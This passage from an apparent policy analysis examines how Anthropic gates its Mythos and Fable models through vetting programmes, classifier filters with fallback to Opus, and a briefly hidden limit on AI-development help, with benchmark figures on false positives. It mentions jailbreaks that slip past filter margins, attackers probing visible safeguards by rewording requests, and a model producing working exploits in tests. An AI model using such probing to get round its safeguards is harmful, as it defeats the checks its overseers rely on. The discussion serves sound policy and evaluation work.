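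Small maintainers could also struggle to get access even when invited. Curl's lead developer accepted an offer of access through a Linux Foundation project and signed a contract, but never received access. After some weeks he agreed to let someone else run the model and send him the results. Large organisations had other ways to seek access, and Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it.

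Anthropic has since done more for people outside large companies. Individuals, including volunteer maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards, can apply for Defense Access. In August the company announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. These measures make it cheaper to find flaws but do less to relieve the shortage of people to fix them, because the credits don't pay volunteers for their time.

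Organisations in poorer countries face more obstacles. Defense Access requires a paid plan, and its higher tiers also require certificates and security controls that a small team may not be able to afford. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others as quickly as possible, but a hospital abroad can't speed this up by improving its own security.

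### Private companies as gatekeepers

A developer that runs a vetting programme decides who counts as a defender, and that decision can affect who wins business as well as who is safe. A security company that can build Mythos into its product has an advantage over a rival that can't, even if the rival's staff are better. If the developer also sells its own security product, as Anthropic does with Claude Security, it is deciding which of its competitors get access.

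An earlier version of *Cyber Verification Program* gives some reasons Anthropic might turn an organisation away, including doubts about its identity, a main business that isn't defensive, and customers that are mostly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access. This test is reasonable for a firm that a hostile government controls, but it also penalises honest defenders for where they live.

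Publishing reasons at least lets applicants see what they need to prove. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days and keeps access to any lower tier it has qualified for. But it must reapply to the same company, which can also withdraw access at its sole discretion.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this one. Such a body could hear appeals from rejected applicants and would have less reason to favour a developer's customers. In October Anthropic was still making the access decisions, with the US government involved in the most sensitive ones. The government is a public authority, but it answers to American voters, and many of the affected organisations are in other countries.

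There is a practical case for letting developers decide who gets access. They know their models' abilities, can see misuse on their own servers and can cut off an account immediately. An official body would need time to build the same expertise, and Anthropic thought it had less than a year. The argument is much stronger for the first few months of an emergency than for a permanent system.

### Leaks and misuse by approved users

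An approved user can misuse the model, share an account or have a password stolen. Wider access is fairer, but it raises the risk of such cases, even if each user is very reliable. Suppose the chance of one of these happening with any one user is 1 in 10,000 each year. With 5,000 users, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 39%. With 100,000 users, the developer should expect about ten cases a year.

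The Cyber Verification Program's rules mainly make access harder to steal or pass on. The two higher tiers limit the number of users and require organisations to control their devices and outgoing network connections. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes the extra users. In Defense Access, the digital keys that let software connect to the model expire within seven days, so a stolen key doesn't work for long. From December 15, 2026, members will have to replace these keys with more secure methods.

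Because Mythos is a hosted model, Anthropic can also cut off someone who has stolen access. But cutting off an account doesn't erase an attack program that the user has already saved. Monitoring therefore has to catch misuse early, which is difficult when the user's approved job is to write attack programs. A tester who secretly targets a former employer may send almost the same requests as one working under a signed contract.

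### The cost to privacy

Vetting requires people to give up information that ordinary customers can keep private. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym has to show Anthropic a passport or similar document. Security teams may also reveal weaknesses in their own systems in their requests. A thief who obtained a month of these conversations, stored for monitoring meant to prevent attacks, could use them to break into those systems.

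Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which began as a plan for large customers to keep the data in cloud storage they control. By default, the customer's own staff would do any human review. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and that it gives them the same privacy as storing no data. Until the system is ready, eligible organisations can use the models without data retention.

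This suits a bank that worries about outsiders reading its files. It offers less protection when the bank's own security team is the problem, because that team might be reviewing the alerts. It also does little for individual researchers, who have to let Anthropic store their data to join.

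## Automatic filters and the usefulness they cost

Anthropic can vet the security testers who apply for Mythos 5, but it sells Fable 5 to anyone, so it screens the requests of customers it mostly hasn't vetted. A filter lets far more people use the model than a vetting programme could, but it keeps some of the model's abilities from people who mean no harm. Fable 5 is a good case for measuring that loss because outside testers ran their usual tests on it around its launch in June 2026, and several counted how often the filters interfered.

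### How Fable 5 screens a request

Suppose a nurse uploads a folder of hospital guidelines and asks Fable 5 to summarise them. Classifiers check the request for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A page about a virus in the guidelines could therefore trigger the filter even if the nurse wrote only "summarise these".

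If the classifiers flag nothing, Fable 5 starts to answer. They can still stop it partway through.

If the filters flag a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sends it to an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the message that triggered the filter is still in the conversation and can trigger it again. Opus also has its own safety checks, which may block the request a second time.

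When a filter flags a request, developers who build Fable 5 into their own software get a refusal with a category as the reason, unless they have set up a fallback. A false positive that would give an app user a slightly weaker answer can therefore stop a developer's program altogether.

### Where to set the boundary

A classifier like this usually gives each request a score for how likely it is to belong to a restricted category, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. With a lower cutoff, the filter misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the developer has to build a better classifier, which takes longer than moving the cutoff.

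In its account of the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic places requests on a scale from harmless to harmful. A request to combine several software flaws into an attack is clearly harmful. A request to find flaws in a program is ambiguous, because either a defender or an attacker might make it. At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked both. As a safety margin, it also blocked requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being harmful.

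The margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful. Most of them unlock one narrow behaviour, and a jailbreak that gets a request just past the filter will often unlock something in the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. The margin doesn't protect in this way against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

To release Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic gave it a much wider margin than any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company put the filters' robustness and coverage first and left precision for after the launch.

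The biology filter was the widest. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough for Fable 5, partly because of tests on Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. In one, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task. Scientists use these viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the ability to make such predictions could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

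In another exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert and the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise. It would be dangerous if the model did the same for someone making a weapon.

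Anthropic also tells users when the filter activates, and this openness leads to some of the false positives. An attacker can send many versions of a request and see which ones get through, which makes a narrow boundary harder to defend. After replacing a hidden limit on AI-development requests with a visible fallback, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower (quoted by Willison, 2026).

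### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Like the detectors for GPT-2's text, a filter can make far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 100 out of a million sessions with a model are harmful. The filter flags 5% of all sessions, or 50,000, and catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones. The other 49,901 are harmless, or about 99.8% of all the flagged sessions.

That figure looks bad largely because harmful sessions are rare. If a far more precise filter caught the same 99 harmful sessions and flagged only 1,000 in total, about 90% of its flags would still be wrong.

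A more useful measure is the number of harmless sessions the developer blocks to catch one more harmful one. In the same example, suppose Anthropic could narrow the filter so that it flagged 10,000 sessions and caught 95 of the harmful ones. The filter would block about 40,000 fewer harmless sessions but miss four more harmful ones, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to one. Narrowing it would be an easy choice if the harm were an insulting poem, but most people would probably keep the wider filter if the harm were serious help with a biological weapon, especially since the 10,000 blocked users could still get an answer from Opus.

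Anthropic doesn't know the real numbers well enough to do this sum. It can count flagged sessions, but nobody can count the harmful sessions that the filter missed.

### How often the filters fired

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model before release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, Fortuin and Fernandez (2026) ran the model on everyday tasks for AI agents. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from several other testers, including those behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test on multiple-choice exam questions.

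| Source of the figure | What the testers counted | Share refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Realistic work tasks | 2% |
| Fortuin and Fernandez | About 940 agent tasks | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten different tests | About 8% |
| *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* | Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
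| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | 120 exam questions | 36% |

These rates differ mostly because the testers asked about different subjects. The units also differ, since a session can contain dozens of requests while an exam question is only one.

The tests suggest that the 5% average is closer to one user in 20 triggering the filter in every session than to every user triggering it in one session out of 20. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded came from science questions. Vals AI, which tests models in fields including law, finance and programming, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

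The small exam test shows the same pattern. The tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Opus answered all 120. Fable 5's filter blocked 43: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

The tester chose five of the eight subjects because they were in or near the restricted areas, so the 36% rate doesn't represent ordinary use. More philosophy and less biology would have lowered it. The results for individual subjects are more informative, though 15 questions is a small sample. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover after intense exercise. The filter blocked a larger share of high-school biology questions than of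 virology questions, so it evidently reacts to the general subject much more than to the danger of the question.

The filter blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security, which seems to contradict Vals AI's results. But exam questions test knowledge of security, and the filter may react more to requests for security work. Fortuin and Fernandez's results fit that explanation. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks, all of which Opus 4.8 completed. Four were defensive security reviews, including a request to check a web application for flaws before its launch, and another five were routine analyses of biological data.

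### What a blocked request costs the user

If Opus answers as a fallback, the user loses only the difference between its answer and Fable 5's, but with no fallback the user loses the whole answer. Vals AI's results show how much these two losses can differ.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports two sets of scores, one in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

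The gap of about 38 points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. A student using the app with fallback on would hardly have noticed the filter, since the combined system got 93% of the questions right. A developer who hadn't set up a fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of the questions.

Exam questions understate how much a fallback lowers performance, because Opus 4.8 is very good at them. On the harder tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it did alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where the filter switched to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. These were different tasks, so the drop from 22.8% isn't a precise measure of the filter's effect. Over all tasks, Fable 5 with fallback passed 22.0%, two points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it was only one point behind on the tasks it did alone.

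The clearest comparison is between the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Opus 5, the newer and cheaper Opus model, scored 52.3%. Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards therefore removed more than half of the larger model's lead over Opus 5 on this test.

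Anthropic charges for a request even if the biology, distillation or AI-development filter blocks it before the model has written anything, and it charges separately for the answer from Opus. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since an attacker who tries thousands of wordings has to pay for each one. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity filter blocks at that point. Anthropic says it charges for the categories that had the fewest false positives as of September 2026, so relatively few harmless users should have to pay.

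### The case for blocking nearly all biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests at first, but said the company had wanted to release the model safely "as soon as we could". Anthropic later wrote that waiting for a better biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

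This is a strong argument for the launch decision. If Anthropic had waited, biologists would have been about where the filter left them, using Opus 4.8, while programmers and lawyers would have had to wait for a model they could otherwise use immediately. The comparison is less favourable for a developer whose program stopped because it had no fallback, but that developer could have stayed with Opus.

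The argument for the wide filter weakens once Anthropic has a more precise one, because the wide filter then no longer gets the model to anyone sooner. Anthropic released the more precise one on August 6, about two months after launch, so its estimate of the delay was reasonable.

By then, biologists could also use Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the model answers biology and chemistry questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas. Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. A biology teacher who switched to Opus 5 would have lost little and avoided the interruptions.

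### The August 2026 update

To make the biology filter more precise, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, wrote new training examples based on the rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still caught harmful requests and professional research that could be dual-use.

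In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare workers with more clinical tasks. Dual-use subjects such as virology and drug design stayed blocked.

If the new filter catches everything it should, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. But in September Anthropic described the figure more narrowly, as a drop in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. That description leaves out fallbacks on research questions.

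Tests by LatchBio, a biological data analysis company, show that the update did little for researchers. In September, the company ran Fable 5.1 on biology tasks 10,552 times. The model answered only seven of the 100 tasks in one set related to developing medicines. It refused all the long tasks and nearly all the biosecurity tasks.

Some of these refusals match the stated danger. Fable 5.1 almost always refused to study how viruses escape the immune system or how germs resist drugs. It also refused to analyse how a patient's genes might affect their response to a medicine, which is harder to connect with a weapon. But it never refused work on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it would help write software that prepares data for analysis.

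Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun work. Typically, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. The filter may have reacted to the data as the model opened it, which would fit Anthropic's screening of files as well as messages. A researcher can't easily avoid this by rewording the request, and may lose the work already done if there is no fallback.

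The surrounding software also affected refusal rates. On the same set of biology tasks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it through a program called Pi, but 16.8% of the time through Anthropic's Claude Code. A laboratory therefore has to test the model with its own software to find out whether the model will do the work it needs.

### Cybersecurity filters on later models

Anthropic also relaxed the cybersecurity filter when it released Fable 5.1, and expected it to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session. Part of that reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 could not do. Anthropic still redirects requests to write attacks, test a network by breaking into it, or search for flaws in compiled programs, where the original code isn't available.

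The remaining restrictions still matter a great deal for some work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model needed a fallback on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. If those tasks counted as failures, the score would fall from 22.90% to 10.69%, but the overall Vals score would fall only from 67.87% to 66.85%. Even a legal research test lost about a point, although law isn't a restricted subject.

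When Fable 5.1 was released, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output in its tests. Its earlier figure for Fable 5, 8%, was the share of tasks that used a fallback. A long task can need a fallback for only a few sentences, so the two figures don't show how much the filter improved.

OpenAI set a similar limit on GPT-6 Astra in the same month. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security problems and helps fix them, but refuses to write an attack that proves a flaw is real. The limit is sensible because a defender can often repair a flaw without a working attack, but it hampers defenders who must show a sceptical manager or software maintainer that a flaw is serious.

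OpenAI trains its models to refuse forbidden requests, runs classifiers around them, and also looks for abuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it works. For Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals and into safeguards that consider other conversations, which could help catch someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses forbidden requests more robustly as a result, but a security team can't tell from this how often it will refuse permitted ones.

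### Stored conversations

Anthropic introduced the filters along with a rule that it stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. It uses the stored conversations to look for attacks and to identify false positives, so users give up some privacy partly in return for more precise filters later.

Individual subscribers lost little, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out. The rule mainly affected businesses, including those that use Fable 5 through another company's cloud service. A law firm that had promised clients that no supplier would store their files could not use the model, even for work unrelated to any restricted subject, until Anthropic began to exempt eligible organisations. Counts of fallbacks don't include this lost use, because customers who don't use the model never trigger the filter.

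The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. The questions have to stay secret, since a developer that had seen them could train a model on the answers. Anthropic promised not to train on the stored data, but the foundation would still have had to hand over the questions.

### Scores that don't show what users get

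The filters also made it harder for customers to learn how good the model was. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so a tester who looked only at the answers could credit Fable 5 with work that Opus had done. Testers who searched the logs had to choose between scoring only Fable 5's own answers, which left out the tasks it refused, and reporting a blended score for both models. Testing Mythos 5 would have shown what the underlying model could do, but independent testers and most customers couldn't use it.

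Vals AI dealt with this by publishing scores with and without the fallback to Opus. Customers who plan to use the fallback can look at the first score, and those whose software can't handle a change of model can look at the second. Either score can become outdated, because Anthropic can change the filters without changing the model or its name.

It did so when it restored Fable 5 in July with a stricter cybersecurity filter. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor compares its test results from before and after. On a set of software tasks, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, still well above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, where the model must find out why a running system has failed. The debugging score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for connecting pieces of software fell by only two points. On professional work outside software,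 the score hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A company that chose Fable 5 for debugging in June would have needed to test it again in July.

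## The reasons developers give and other motives

A complete argument for a safety limit has four premises:

1. The feature makes a serious harm possible.
2. The limit would reduce that harm.
3. No narrower measure would do as well.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the usefulness lost.

If any of the four premises is false, the argument fails. A voice-copying tool may be dangerous, for example, but withholding it achieves little if fraudsters can buy an equally good one elsewhere. Developers rarely argue for all four premises in public, and each of their usual justifications supports at most one.

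| What the developer tells the public | What this supports | What it leaves unargued |
|---|---|---|
| The model did something dangerous in our tests | A serious harm is possible | Whether the limit would prevent it |
| Defenders need time to fix their systems | The limit would reduce the harm | Whether a filter could have bought the same time |
| Our safeguards aren't ready | No narrower measure would do | How dangerous the model is without them |
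| Few users will notice | Little usefulness is lost | How much those few lose, and how much harm the limit avoids |
| Our terms already forbid this use | None of the four premises | The whole argument |

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the first three of these reasons, more than most developers give, but said much less about what everyone else would lose by waiting.

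### How dangerous Mythos Preview was

The best evidence of danger came from tests of whether Mythos Preview could attack software, not just find flaws in it. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack less than 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. The test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these attacks wouldn't have taken over anyone's computer. Most of them relied on the same two flaws, and without those flaws the model usually produced only a partial attack.

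Attacks were also becoming cheap. The 1,000 runs that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost about $20,000 in computing. Many organisations had been safe mainly because skilled attackers were too expensive to use against them.

AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for software flaws, questioned how unusual the model's abilities were. It gave other models the code from Anthropic's published examples, and all eight that it tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system spotted it, including OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Another company, Vidoc Security, reported that Opus 4.6, which was already publicly available, found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, though GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

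These results are less damaging than they look because AISLE had shown the models the function that contained the flaw, while Mythos Preview had to find it. AISLE's founder later tested the repaired FreeBSD code too, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Only gpt-oss-120b, and to a limited extent one other model, correctly identified the repaired code as safe. Several others, including gpt-oss-20b, reported nonexistent flaws in it every time, so their warnings about the original code don't show that they had detected the real flaw.

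Both companies left open the possibility that Mythos Preview was better at building attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the model could take over entire small, weakly defended corporate networks in simulations. The premise that serious harm was possible is therefore fairly well supported for attacks, but weaker for finding flaws, since cheaper models could already do part of that work.

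Anthropic's own rules didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that it considered those risks low. The policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, and a wave of computer break-ins at hospitals could be serious without qualifying. But because the decision was made outside the policy, outsiders had no written threshold to compare with the test results.

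### Whether a narrower measure would have worked

Anthropic said in April that its filters weren't ready for a model like Mythos Preview, but nine weeks later it put Fable 5 on general sale with filters. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) remarked on the speed of the change. On June 2, seven days before the launch, Anthropic still wrote that it knew of no developer with good enough safeguards.

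Anthropic can't have built its filters in a week, so it must already have been close to finishing them on June 2, though they may not have been ready in April. But the filters it launched were crude. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. A filter that blocks nearly everything about a subject is easier to build than a precise one, so Anthropic might have built one sooner. It would still have had to check that attackers couldn't get past it.

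The April claim was therefore plausible, but it could only be true for a short time. A developer that limits or withholds a feature because no narrower measure exists should say how it is trying to build one and when it will reconsider the decision.

### Publicity, computing power, liability and rivals

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the alarm over Mythos two days after the announcement. NewsX quotes his reply to a post from AISLE: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." This implies that Anthropic believed its own warnings, whereas the more common charge is that it was frightening people to get attention. LeCun doesn't oppose every safety measure. In June, after the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he compared the ban to outlawing the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety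 yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

There is better evidence for the charge that Anthropic lacked the computing power to release Mythos, and some of it comes from Anthropic. Before the April announcement, the company accidentally made public a draft post about the model. According to The Information, the draft called Mythos very expensive to serve and said that Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release," a condition unrelated to hacking.

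Anthropic was also short of capacity for the models it already sold. Its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it had cut customers' usage limits at busy times. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that, according to several people with knowledge of the matter, Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it could serve customers. Around the end of April, the White House opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies, citing computing capacity as well as security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

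Lee (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic maintained safety was its only motive. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a spokesperson responded to the report about the White House by saying, "Compute is not a constraint." But that statement was about adding some 70 companies, and Anthropic could have had plenty of servers for them and far too few for the general public. In June, it included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks because it lacked capacity, which suggests that this was the case.

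The shortage of servers would therefore probably have delayed a general release even if Mythos had been harmless. Evidence also suggests that the danger alone would have been enough to delay it. In February, before giving its own staff wide use of an early version, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It had never done this before. The check was private and took place weeks before any announcement, so it neither generated publicity nor eased the shortage.

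Legal liability is a less suspicious motive, because companies mostly face lawsuits over real injuries. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after several families sued, alleging the same harm that the limit was meant to prevent. But fear of lawsuits can make a limit too broad, because a company is more likely to be sued for naming a stranger in a photograph than for failing to describe a blind user's grandchildren.

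Withholding a model also keeps rivals from learning from it. Understanding AI gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose main ideas competitors copied within months. This motive explains little about the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, since Google and Microsoft both had access to it through Glasswing, though only for security work. It matters much more for one of the limits on Fable 5.

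### The hidden limit on AI development

Anthropic published a 319-page system card with Fable 5 on June 9. On page 13, it disclosed that the model would secretly give weaker answers to requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

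Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers more quickly build systems as risky as Anthropic's, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The company acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

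Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. He imagined an Alzheimer's researcher finding that the model became "a bit dumb" whenever the work turned to AI.

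Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance ..." a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The company had hidden the limit so that it could release the model sooner, and it warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests.

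Lambert welcomed the change but wrote in Interconnects that it didn't fully restore trust. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026).

The secrecy harmed more people than the few who would have unknowingly received weakened answers. Any AI researcher whose code failed would have had to wonder whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had interfered. Neyshabur's Alzheimer's researcher would have had the same doubt. Anthropic's description suggests that such work would have been unaffected, but the researcher couldn't have checked.

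No one else could have checked the 0.03% figure either. Outside testers measured the false positives of Fable 5's biology filter by counting refusals, but a hidden limit produces no refusals. The quick reversal also undermines any claim that no milder measure would have worked, since Anthropic was already using a visible fallback for three other subjects.

The competitive interest mattered because the limit fell on Anthropic's rivals and on independent researchers, but not on Anthropic. In the revised system card, Anthropic called the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that the leading company was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research. By August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was reporting that its AI research had become significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as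 fast. If the worry is that AI development is moving too fast, Anthropic's own use of the model adds to the problem. That worry justifies the limit only if Anthropic is also safer than the developers it holds back. That may be true, but a company is least able to judge itself on this point.

### Why a mixed motive calls for more evidence

Critics can't show that a limit is wrong just by showing that it is profitable, because none of the four premises is about the developer's motives. If a model can help someone break into a power company, and withholding it is the only way to prevent that without unacceptable drawbacks, then withholding it is right even if the developer also hopes to impress investors.

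The public usually depends on the developer for the facts, because the developer has the model, ran the tests and decided which results to publish. When the developer also gains from the limit, its claims deserve less trust, and it should offer more evidence that others can confirm. The same applies to its critics. AISLE sells a rival way of finding software flaws, so it had an interest in showing that Mythos wasn't special. But it named the models it had tried and later published the test that counted against it.

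Business interests can influence even sincere safety reasons. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic believes its safety reasons and that its safety policies keep turning out to be good for business. People who sincerely believe they are the most careful developer will find it easy to accept an argument for holding back everyone else. LeCun raises the same danger when he uses the word "self-delusion".

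### What outsiders can check

Published tests are the easiest evidence to examine if the developer gives enough detail for others to repeat them. AISLE and Vidoc could challenge Anthropic because it had published examples of flaws that maintainers had already fixed. But tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so the company's conclusions depended more on judgement, including reports from its own staff.

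Independent evaluators can examine that judgement if the developer lets them see the evidence behind it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with the risk that AI might automate research in dangerous fields. Anthropic later cited the report in support of the AI-development limit. METR (2026) agreed, partly on the basis of its own tests, that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to show this.

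Outsiders can also compare a developer's stated condition for lifting a limit with what had changed when the developer lifted it. For Mythos, Anthropic's public condition was better safeguards, and the leaked condition was greater efficiency. By June Anthropic had new filters and a much lower price, so the release fits both conditions. A developer could settle doubts about its motives by publishing all its conditions at the start, including the commercial ones.

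Finally, outsiders can ask what the limit costs the developer. A company's safety reasons are more believable if it gives up sales by withholding a product, though it might also think the good publicity is worth the lost sales. The cost can be hard to estimate. Withholding Mythos Preview looks expensive if Anthropic could have served millions of customers, but if it lacked the servers, it had few sales to lose. The cost of the hidden limit on Fable 5 is easier to estimate. The limit affected 3 requests in 10,000, many of them probably from competitors, so it cost Anthropic almost nothing until people found out about it.

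## Whether withholding prevents harm

A developer can test in its own laboratory whether a model is dangerous, but finding out whether withholding the model prevents harm is harder, because that depends on what attackers would have done with the model and what they can do without it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The harm without the release is rarely zero, since attackers keep using the tools they already have. If criminals would cause $100 million of damage a year with a new model and $90 million without it, the marginal risk is $10 million a year, which is the most that withholding the model could prevent.

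Critics of withholding often argue that if every attacker has a substitute, the marginal risk of releasing the model is zero. Withholding it then stops no attacker, while honest users still lose a tool. This logic is sound, so the dispute is about whether a particular attacker has another tool that is good enough for a particular job.

Researchers often haven't checked whether withholding prevents harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) looked at seven kinds of misuse of open-weight models, including scams, disinformation and cyberattacks. They counted only misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allowed. They found that in most cases earlier studies hadn't clearly measured this. For example, a study that gets a model to write a convincing scam email proves little unless scammers had trouble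 writing one before.

The answer also depends on the baseline a developer compares its model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists several in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. Suppose there were 100 serious attacks a year before AI, and three companies' models raise the number in turn to 110, 120 and 130. The third company can truthfully say either that its model adds 10 attacks to what its rivals' models already allow, or that AI has added 30.

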